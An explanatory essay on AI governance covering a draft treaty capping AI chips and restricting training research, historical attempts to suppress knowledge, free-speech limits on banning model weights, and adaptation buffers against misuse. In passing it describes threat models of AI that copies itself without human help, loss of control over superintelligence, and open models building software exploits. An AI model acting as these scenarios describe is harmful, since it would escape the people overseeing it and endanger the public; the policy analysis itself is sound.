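Without any improvement in methods, the same cluster would take 2,500 years to match Grok 4. So almost all of the danger from a cluster this small comes from future research.

Anyone can already download models that score about as well as Grok 4, so matching it wouldn't be a catastrophe. The last column matters more, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. A hundredfold safety margin adds only four years if progress is threefold a year, and about one year if it is sixtyfold.

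Lowering the cluster limit wouldn't help for long either. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the online draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also sets the limit at 16 H100s but notes that this is twice the number the book calls clearly safe. If progress is threefold a year, halving the limit would add about seven and a half months to the time before a year of training could match Grok 4. If progress is sixtyfold a year, it would add two months.

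Scher and colleagues draw the same conclusion for monitoring in general. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, governments must watch clusters a third as large each year to get the same protection. A monitoring threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single RTX 5090 in about four years, or in less than two if the compute needed fell tenfold each year.

Which rate would apply under a treaty is uncertain. The faster estimates might hold because small teams could still learn from existing models through distillation, or the slower ones might hold because nobody could legally run the large experiments that have produced or confirmed some of the most valuable methods. Chip limits alone probably wouldn't stop research, because about half of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied would have been possible with eight H100s.

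### Restricting research

The draft therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on methods for training on scattered computers, and on improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The coalition's technical agency would classify each restricted activity as "controlled" (monitored by governments) or "banned". Member countries would have to prevent banned research and couldn't help with it, including by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". The agency could also restrict other approaches, such as AI modeled on the brain, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

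The draft would keep research on particular applications legal, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for specific tasks. But a better training method can be useful both for a medical model and for a general one, so officials would have to make many difficult decisions about individual projects. Scher and colleagues also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad. They want to exclude obviously safe software such as spellcheckers, but a narrow definition might encourage researchers to look for a new kind of AI that it didn't cover.

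To enforce the restrictions, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighboring fields and penalizes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they work now and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and could claim asylum abroad. If the United States and China agreed that a site was suspicious, the host government would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. A country that found someone building superintelligence could impose sanctions, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it.

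How intrusive this would be depends partly on how many people officials would have to watch. Scher and colleagues offer several estimates:

| Group | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
| People critical to frontier AI development | hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | 5,000 |
| People attending the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
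| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | several million to tens of millions |

Tracking the first two groups seems feasible, since a few thousand well-known specialists at a few dozen companies are easy to find. That might be enough to slow research on today's large models, but it wouldn't cover a self-taught programmer with an unusual idea. Scher and colleagues concede that work on an alternative to current AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Byrnes expects this situation, so the draft offers the least protection if he is right.

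AI could also do the research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought people could safely go on using existing models, because it wasn't obvious that those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's later findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up research there. If so, interviewing human researchers wouldn't be enough, and inspectors would also need to know what people were asking the models to do. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be.

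### What would stay legal

| | No permission needed | With approval or monitoring | Illegal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyist | running open models at home; training or fine-tuning with up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | a larger training run, within the limits | publishing a banned training method |
| University | keeping up to 16 H100s; research on specific applications | a bigger cluster; training with approved methods up to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; "controlled" research | doing, teaching or publishing banned research |
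| Start-up | building products on existing models | running those models on a large cluster; training specialized models, sometimes above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | training a new general-purpose model above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |

A hobbyist would notice little of the restriction, since one RTX 5090 would take nearly four years to reach the reporting threshold. It would affect a university's computer science department much more, because many of its staff work on improving general training methods. A professor might have to drop both a research project and the course based on it.

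Start-ups that use AI to make other products could mostly carry on, although their models would stop improving. Several start-ups trying to improve AI itself would lose their purpose. Flapping Airplanes' search for cheaper training and Pluralis's work on internet training both appear to fall within the restricted categories, no matter how few chips the companies use.

### Which losses of control are permanent

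Governments that don't want such a treaty now may want one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also worked on the draft, lists 15 developments that could take that option away and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Developments |
| --- | --- |
| Reversible | owners defeat chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; states don't punish violations |
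| Difficult to reverse | governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; training on scattered computers improves; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; relations between countries change |
| Almost impossible to reverse | training methods keep improving; someone finds a new kind of AI or gets dangerous abilities from more inference; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases AI that can survive and copy itself without human help |

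These are judgments rather than measurements, but the pattern is sensible, because a government can reverse its policy on inspections more easily than anyone can withdraw a published method from the researchers who already know it.

Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, if it could substantially help to build a model that would, or if someone could modify it to do either. A very good automated AI researcher would therefore qualify even if it couldn't hurt anyone itself.

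Once a developer had trained such a model, banning further training wouldn't be enough. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody has found a reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Officials would have to monitor the developer's inference and make sure nobody took the weights out of the building.

If the weights got out anyway, the controls would have to reach every cluster able to run the model, including small ones. Llama 3 405B, for example, runs on eight H100s, and MIRI's draft would let a team keep 16 without registering them. That limit wouldn't stop a team from running a dangerous model of the same size. Barnett thinks it could then become effectively impossible to stop people from using the model.

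Barnett recommends five things that governments could do now without halting AI development:

- find out where AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location;
- keep chip manufacturing in a small number of places;
- pay for research on ways to monitor what chips are doing;
- make developers report their models' capabilities, their hardware and any dangerous incidents;
- hold talks between the United States and China, and share information about data centers.

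The first recommendation would affect small teams most. Barnett suggests limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead, which would keep the chips in large, easily monitored data centers. A small team could still do most of the same work, but a cloud company could see that it was using the chips and cut it off.

Barnett can't say how long governments have, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early. The lack of a clear warning sign is a good reason to take modest precautions such as recording chip sales, but a weaker reason for a research ban, which would do significant harm even if the danger turned out to be decades away.

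### If anyone could cause a catastrophe

Restricting chips might eventually not be enough, because dangerous AI could run or even be trained on a home computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this kind of problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In his main thought experiment, he considers what would have happened if people could have made an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, without plutonium or enriched uranium.

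In Bostrom's scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But persuading other physicists not to publish related work would have meant telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out. Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have been nearly impossible. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon their cities and live without glass or electricity, while the police search homes and pay informers.

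Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a level at which devastation becomes extremely likely unless society leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

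1. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
2. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate.
3. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over ten years. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

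Bostrom concludes that if individuals could cause destruction on this scale with easily available materials, a general defense would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Sometimes this surveillance would have to be in place before anyone made the invention, because even one use could be too many. According to the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Bostrom has described a version in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras, and AI monitors the recordings.

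Bostrom told the newspaper that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". It describes what a general defense would require if the hypothesis were true. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his view that the strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He also discusses narrower measures. For example, governments could have a few closely watched companies make DNA for customers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Barnett similarly proposes renting AI chips to small buyers instead of selling them.

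### Liberty, abuse and the case for acting early

The obvious objection to universal surveillance is that a government could use it against critics, minorities or political opponents, who would have no private place to organize. A system built to catch the rare person who wants to destroy the world could help a dictator stay in power permanently. Someone who thinks a permanent dictatorship is more likely than the catastrophe should oppose the system even if it would work as intended.

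Another objection is that a catastrophe may require someone who wants to cause it, and *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another essay on the forum, argues that few people want a global disaster. This is a good reply where the danger comes from terrorists, but it doesn't address MIRI's main concern, that a well-meaning team might build a superintelligence it can't control. Millions of people might be willing to build a very capable AI if they thought it was safe.

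Scher and colleagues want a treaty soon, while training a dangerous model still takes thousands of chips and inspectors can concentrate on data centers and a limited number of specialists. If research continues until a gaming card is enough, governments may have to choose between intrusive surveillance and none at all. The treaty is meant to keep them from facing that choice. Scher and colleagues doubt that watching everyone's computers would be possible, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" whether it would work or not.

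This is a reasonable argument about timing, but acting early would also limit liberty. Under the draft, officials could question scientists about their work and punish them for publishing it. Anyone who broke the training limits without authorization would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical agency could immediately expand the list of restricted research, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

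Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, public reporting and shared control between countries as safeguards. They also argue that doing nothing carries a greater risk of tyranny, because an obedient superintelligence might give unrivaled power to whoever controlled it, possibly as few as one to ten people. This argument will convince only those who think somebody is likely to build superintelligence soon. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a mistake to plan around superintelligence. By their reasoning, the draft would certainly cause harm in order to prevent a harm that is unlikely.

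Even for those who share MIRI's fears, the argument depends on the research restrictions working for a long time. If they slowed progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year, it would take about 30 years, instead of seven, before a year of training on 16 H100s could match Grok 4. Less effective restrictions would postpone the choice about home computers by only a few years. Scher and colleagues hope that researchers would use the time to learn how to control superintelligence, after which governments could lift the restrictions.

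## Has widely published knowledge been restricted before?

MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to stop scientists from publishing or teaching certain ways to train AI. Governments and scientists have tried before to hold back knowledge that was already spreading, with widely varying results. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, raises nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and germline engineering as possible models of restraint. A common counterexample is encryption software, which spread despite American export controls in the 1990s.

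How well such restrictions work depends largely on how easily outsiders can detect the activity, whether it requires something scarce, how many people could do it, and how much harm a single violation does.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. The laboratory hired recent physics PhDs who had never worked on weapons and asked them to design a nuclear bomb using only unclassified sources. Two of them, David Dobson and Robert Selden, did most of the work. They rejected the simplest known type of bomb because it seemed too easy, and chose a harder design that uses explosives to squeeze a core of plutonium. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the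 laboratory considered workable.

A real team would have had to carry out those experiments itself. Even so, the result suggests that secrecy about the design wasn't what kept most countries from having a bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that there are no widely publicized reports of anyone other than a state having any.

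The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the enriched uranium or plutonium. Over 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the plants that produced these materials, and only about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, assumes that one bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Making that much takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide for long.

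Scarcity doesn't explain everything, because Japan and Germany could afford such plants and have chosen not to build bombs. Both rely on American protection, and both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has failed several times. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while it was a member, North Korea left and tested a bomb in 2006, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to several countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. But these failures added only a few nuclear states over several decades.

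Secrecy did more good when few people understood the subject. Mark and Scher describe how physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding results in 1940, before the US government required it. One unpublished paper showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. They might have done better if they had seen the American result.

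By 1979 it was much harder to keep such secrets. *The Progressive*, a small American magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified information and had worked out the design from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. A federal judge blocked publication, though he accepted that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb would also take a large industry. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article.

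The government won in court but failed to suppress the idea, because other people could work it out from the same public information. The failure did little damage because readers of the article still lacked the plutonium needed to build a bomb.

### Encryption

Encryption software requires no scarce material, like plutonium, that governments could control. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people send emails that governments couldn't read. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. US law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a license. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether to charge Zimmermann, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a printed book. Export rules didn't cover books, and volunteers in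 Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version to rebuild the program.

Companies were easier to control. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys instead of the 128-bit keys in its US version. Guessing a 128-bit key takes up to about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many attempts as guessing a 40-bit one. In 1995 a French researcher decrypted a message from the export version in eight days on borrowed computers. For several years, the controls left millions of ordinary users with weaker protection, while anyone determined to have strong encryption could download PGP.

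US export controls on encryption had little effect on foreign competitors. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. In 2000 the US government largely dropped the controls and let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials.

PGP, an encryption program, was hard to restrict because it needed no special hardware and every copy worked as well as the original. Controls on AI training have an advantage over controls on encryption, because a small team could write encryption software as strong as anything a large company sold, but a small team that trains a language model from scratch gets one far weaker than a frontier lab's.

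### Genetic engineering

Biologists have tried to restrict their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these rules a condition of its grants.

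The Asilomar moratorium was a request for a short delay in a few experiments that relatively few laboratories could do. Many of those laboratories depended on public grants, so a scientist who broke the later rules risked losing funding as well as colleagues' respect. Even so, in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules by using a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH hadn't yet certified, and the public learned about it only months later.

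Germline editing, which makes inheritable changes to DNA, has been a longer test of such restrictions. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible to use it to make babies until it was safer and had broad public support. Many countries also banned it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born the next year. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy but had not made them public.

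He lost his university post, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practicing medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The norm evidently deterred many others, since laboratories around the world had the necessary tools and very few people tried. But it didn't stop him, and it has weakened since. In 2025 at least two American start-ups said they were working toward editing embryos safely.

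He revealed what he had done because he wanted credit for being first. A company that trained a forbidden AI model could use it privately to write software or trade shares, and might have good reason to keep it secret.

### AI on the same four measures

The table gives rough judgments of these cases and of three kinds of AI work.

| | Visibility | Scarce input | Who could do it | Harm from one violation |
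| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building a nuclear bomb | high | plutonium or enriched uranium | a few dozen states | up to hundreds of thousands of deaths, or a wider war |
| Publishing a bomb design | none until publication | none | many physicists | small unless a reader has the material |
| Sharing encryption software | low | none | anyone with a computer | small, but it can't be undone |
| Editing human embryos | low until a birth | embryos, a fertility clinic and willing parents | thousands of specialists | serious for the children and perhaps their descendants |
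| Frontier training | high | tens of thousands of AI chips | perhaps a few dozen companies and states | catastrophic if the model is dangerous enough |
| Small-scale training | low | little: a few chips, owned or rented | many thousands of teams | usually small today, larger as methods improve |
| Using downloaded weights | very low | none for small models, a server for large ones | anyone who can run the model | depends on the model, and every copy can be copied again |

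Frontier training is the part of AI development most like building a nuclear bomb, because outsiders can look for the chips, electricity and construction it requires. The comparison is weaker in other ways. Millions of people buy chips for legitimate purposes, but few have any use for plutonium. Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test, but nobody outside a data center can tell when a model becomes dangerous. The compute needed for a given AI capability also falls over time, much more than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

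Downloaded weights are as hard to recall as copies of PGP, but one copy of a dangerous model might do far more harm than one copy of an email program. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how governments treat open-weight models, therefore proposes using a safety assessment to decide how openly to release each model. A wrong decision to withhold weights is easy to reverse, unlike a wrong decision to publish them.

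Small-scale training is nearly as hard to detect as software copying, so a government would have to rely on deterrence and norms to restrict it, as with germline editing. That may be enough while one violation does little harm, but it would be a poor defense if a single small team could build something catastrophic, because norms have never had to achieve perfect compliance from thousands of groups.

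Professional norms might work better among the few thousand specialists at the frontier labs. Like the biologists of 1974, they know each other and can recognize a dangerous experiment. But most of them work for companies that compete for customers, so a grant-making agency doesn't have the influence over them that it had over the biologists.

### Are papers and weights speech?

In the United States, a restriction on knowledge also has to comply with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A treaty wouldn't change this, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1950s that treaties can't override constitutional rights.

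Research papers have the strongest protection. Mark and Scher examine a scheme that would classify AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. (Scher also worked on MIRI's draft treaty.) An order against publishing a paper would be a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under a standard from that case, officials must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

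The *Progressive* case is the only one in which a court directly tested the rule that nuclear information is secret from birth, and it ended before any higher court could review the decision. The judge in 1979 also knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas a judge asked to suppress a paper on training methods would have to rely mostly on predictions. Mark and Scher think a restriction on AI research would survive only with hard evidence of the danger. Punishing people after publication may require the government to reveal more of the secret at trial.

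Legal protection for computer code is less certain, and much of the argument goes back to the encryption controls. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper that explained it. Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that his source code was protected, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing, according to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The decision is therefore not binding, though people still cite it for the slogan "code is speech".

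Rozenshtein, a law professor, argues that the slogan goes too far and that model weights generally don't count as expression. A programmer can read a short program and see what it does, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way, and their main use is to tell a computer what to do. He allows that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using AI at all, though most people use models through online services and don't need the weights. Publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would also count as expression, but the government could still restrict it if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message.

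An essay on Lawfare makes the opposing argument that language models are made from expression and produce expression, so they have a good claim to count as "pure speech" and receive the strongest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. If ChatGPT answers that Paul was the best Beatle, the answer may not express the opinion of anyone at OpenAI or of the user, so it is hard to describe as one person speaking to another. The essay still accepts that some laws on AI systems could be unconstitutional.

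A recent case about guns helps the government. New Jersey made it a crime to send files for 3D-printing a gun to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer, and Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that the First Amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code", and that a court has to look at what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code and what it expresses, if anything. The company lost because it hadn't explained what its files expressed. It wasn't enough that someone could learn from them. Krause gave the example of robbing a bank, which can teach people how to rob banks but which nobody has a right to do.

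Most weights would probably fail this test, since people download them mainly to run them. Researchers who study weights to learn how models work would have a better argument. Other appeals courts have given code more protection, and the Supreme Court may settle the matter. The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the company appealed to the Supreme Court in August and that New Jersey responded on November 25 at the justices' request. By early December, the justices hadn't decided whether to hear the case.

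If Rozenshtein is right, the government could ban a company from publishing a model but would struggle to ban a paper explaining how to train it. Limits on chips raise the fewest problems because, as Mark and Scher note, the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware. American law therefore gives the most protection to published methods, which are also the hardest to take back.

### What a license would have to satisfy

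The government could require a license to publish model weights instead of banning publication. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. According to Mark and Scher, these protections mean that the law must state clear standards for approving or refusing a license, officials must decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must justify a refusal.

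By those standards, the government's handling of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a bad template. A court that treated the models as speech would have trouble finding clear standards in a secret directive or an unpublished testing framework.

A court would review the rules more or less strictly depending on what they targeted. If a license depended on the ideas a model expressed, the government would have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. A rule aimed at what a model can do, regardless of any message, would need only a substantial connection to an important interest. The two kinds of rule are hard to tell apart for language models, because testing whether a model helps with biological weapons means testing the text it writes.

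Mark and Scher think some rules could pass even the stricter test. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. A court might likewise accept that publishing a model capable of helping terrorists make a biological weapon creates a similar danger. Mark and Scher expect it to be harder to persuade a court that a model might escape human control.

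Congress would also have to pass a law, since courts are reluctant to let agencies claim major new powers under old statutes. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Even with a new law, an agency that takes a year to write a rule may finish after developers have released two more generations of models.

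### What a ban on open weights could achieve

Whether a ban would work is a separate question from whether it is constitutional. In *Where the Weight Lies*, a November 2026 Lawfare article, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Whether a ban would work depends mostly on whom the government is trying to stop.

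Developers in the United States would be the easiest to stop. Companies such as Thinking Machines have offices and investors, and their staff don't want to go to prison. A ban could also reach the companies that distribute and run models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people who want a banned model would need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which all must obey American law. It compares the ban to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

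To avoid prosecution, Defense Distributed screened its customers and refused to send files to unlicensed people in New Jersey while it fought the state's law in court. But its best-known design, for a plastic pistol, had already been online in 2013. People reportedly downloaded it about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department had it taken down, and copies kept circulating on file-sharing sites.

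Weights have already spread in the same way. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama models only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't recover the ones people had already downloaded. Size isn't much of an obstacle, since a one-terabyte model takes about 22 hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

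Individuals would find it harder to run the largest models. At 4 bits each, Qwen3.8-Max's 2.4 trillion weights take up 1.2 terabytes, which barely fits in the memory of sixteen H100s. Hardly anyone has those at home, but renting them costs about $32 an hour at $2 per chip. Cloud companies could refuse to host banned models, as Tech Policy Press suggests, but they would need to know which model each customer was running. A customer who renamed the files and slightly altered the weights would be hard to catch without inspecting private data. A ban on cloud hosting also wouldn't stop people from running smaller models on their own gaming cards.

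A ban would affect businesses much more than individuals acting in secret. Banks and hospitals would stop using the model, start-ups would stop building on it, and far fewer people would share improved versions. A criminal with a copy on a hard drive could keep using it, though it would fall further behind newer models every month.

Most of the strongest open models come from China, where an American ban doesn't apply. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer loses control of its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. In January 2025 the United States tried to control the export of weights, but exempted any that a developer had published. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong, compares this to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". The next administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

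The Chinese government could order Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek to keep their next models private, which an American ban can't do. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If it imposed them, small teams around the world would lose their main source of strong new models, and no government would have to inspect home computers to enforce the restrictions.

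## Is a restriction useful if some developers escape it?

Even if Washington and Beijing both kept their labs' best models private, some developers would stay out of reach. A lab in a third country might keep training, or an employee might leak a model's weights. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, says people worried about AI tend to treat every force as either zero or unlimited, a bad mental habit that leads them to see a rule as worthless if it misses one dangerous project. How much such a gap matters depends on which danger the restriction is meant to prevent.

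| Danger | What one escape does | What the restriction's value depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse of a capability that becomes common | adds one group that might attack, or many if it publishes the weights | how many people have the capability, and how well prepared their targets are |
| Loss of control over the first superintelligence | may cancel the whole benefit, but only once the escapee gets that far | what people do with the time before then |
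| A race between states | little if the escapee is a small team, a lot if it is a rival power | whether each state expects the others to hold back |

### Misuse

Suppose that each group with a dangerous capability has a one in 10,000 chance of using it for a major attack in any year, independently of the others. With ten such groups, the chance of at least one attack is 0.1 percent a year. With 10,000 groups, it is 63 percent. A restriction that only ten of the 10,000 groups escape would therefore remove nearly all the risk, unless one of the ten put its model online. For an engineered pandemic, though, even 0.1 percent a year may be too high.

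A restriction gets harder to enforce as a fixed level of capability becomes cheaper to reach, because more groups can then reach it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept falling. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

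Toner therefore rejects indefinite nonproliferation as a defense against misuse, but she thinks the threat of attacks still has to be addressed. She calls the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that period, governments and companies know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by helping power companies rework their security, stockpiling protective equipment, or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A restriction with gaps can still lengthen the buffer, and so can better forecasting. Predicting a capability six months earlier gives defenders as much extra time as delaying its spread by six months, and it doesn't require restricting anyone.

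*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the preparation could involve. It divides the path from a model to a disaster into five steps. One of its examples is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer.

| Step | In the example | What could interrupt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | a lab trains a model that writes convincing emails | the lab trains the model to refuse such requests |
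| Diffusion | the criminal gets access to the model | the lab offers it only through a monitored online service |
| Use | the criminal writes to the staff | the company hides their contact details, and the police make punishment likely |
| Initial harm | an employee falls for it and the criminal gets secret files | staff training, automatic warnings, a second approval for sensitive files |
| Impact | a foreign state uses the files to copy a weapon | the company has planted false documents among the real ones |

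Restrictions on AI developers work only at the first two steps. Measures at the last three work equally well whether the model came from OpenAI, came from a lab that escaped the rules, or was stolen. They also don't limit honest users, whereas a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to medical students. Bernardi and colleagues want to keep restrictions, which they compare to cutting carbon emissions. They compare adaptation, meaning the measures at the last three steps, to building sea walls. They expect the balance to shift toward adaptation as more developers can afford to train dangerous models.

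### When the buffer is too short

Hacking in 2026 provides a real example of an adaptation buffer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) says that by March, Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a national intelligence service. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. On October 16, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore had about half a year before anyone could download a similarly capable model.

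How much an extra six months helps depends on how fast defenders work. If they repaired a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems every month, about half would still be vulnerable after three months, a quarter after six and 7 percent after twelve. Each extra month helps, but the danger doesn't end on any particular date. A power company that replaces its control equipment every twenty years would have barely started after a year.

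Two weeks later, Epoch AI's Firefox test showed that the buffer had already run out for one skill, turning published fixes into attacks. Firefox's developers often publish a fix in the source code before the update reaches users, and someone who compares the old code with the new can work out what the flaw was. GLM-5.3 produced attacks on six Firefox releases this way. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. A longer head start in finding old flaws wouldn't solve this problem, because every new fix reveals another flaw. Developers would have to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and the best time to make that change was before attackers could download a model this capable.

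A buffer can also end without warning. Toner notes that somebody might discover a technique that makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. If AI advances very quickly, several such threats may arrive within a couple of years, along with economic and political upheaval, and Toner is pessimistic about how society would cope.

The buffer also helps only the defenders who can use the better model. The programmer who blogs as antirez complains that open-source maintainers outside the access programs miss bugs they could otherwise find, while attackers can get hold of frontier models or train open ones to hack. Much of the world's software depends on code maintained by volunteers, so a restriction that shuts them out wastes some of the time it gives defenders.

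### The case for resilience instead

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a few months can be useful to defenders. They say that testing models before release could give defenders more time and that limiting access might help in the short run, but they object to making restriction the main defense. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open weights, then online access, and perhaps the publication of research and the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

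They also think that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, the controls could fail everywhere at once, and the damage would be greater if society had relied on them and neglected other defenses. Resilience spreads the work of defense among thousands of software companies, hospitals, laboratories and local governments, so one failure doesn't undo the rest.

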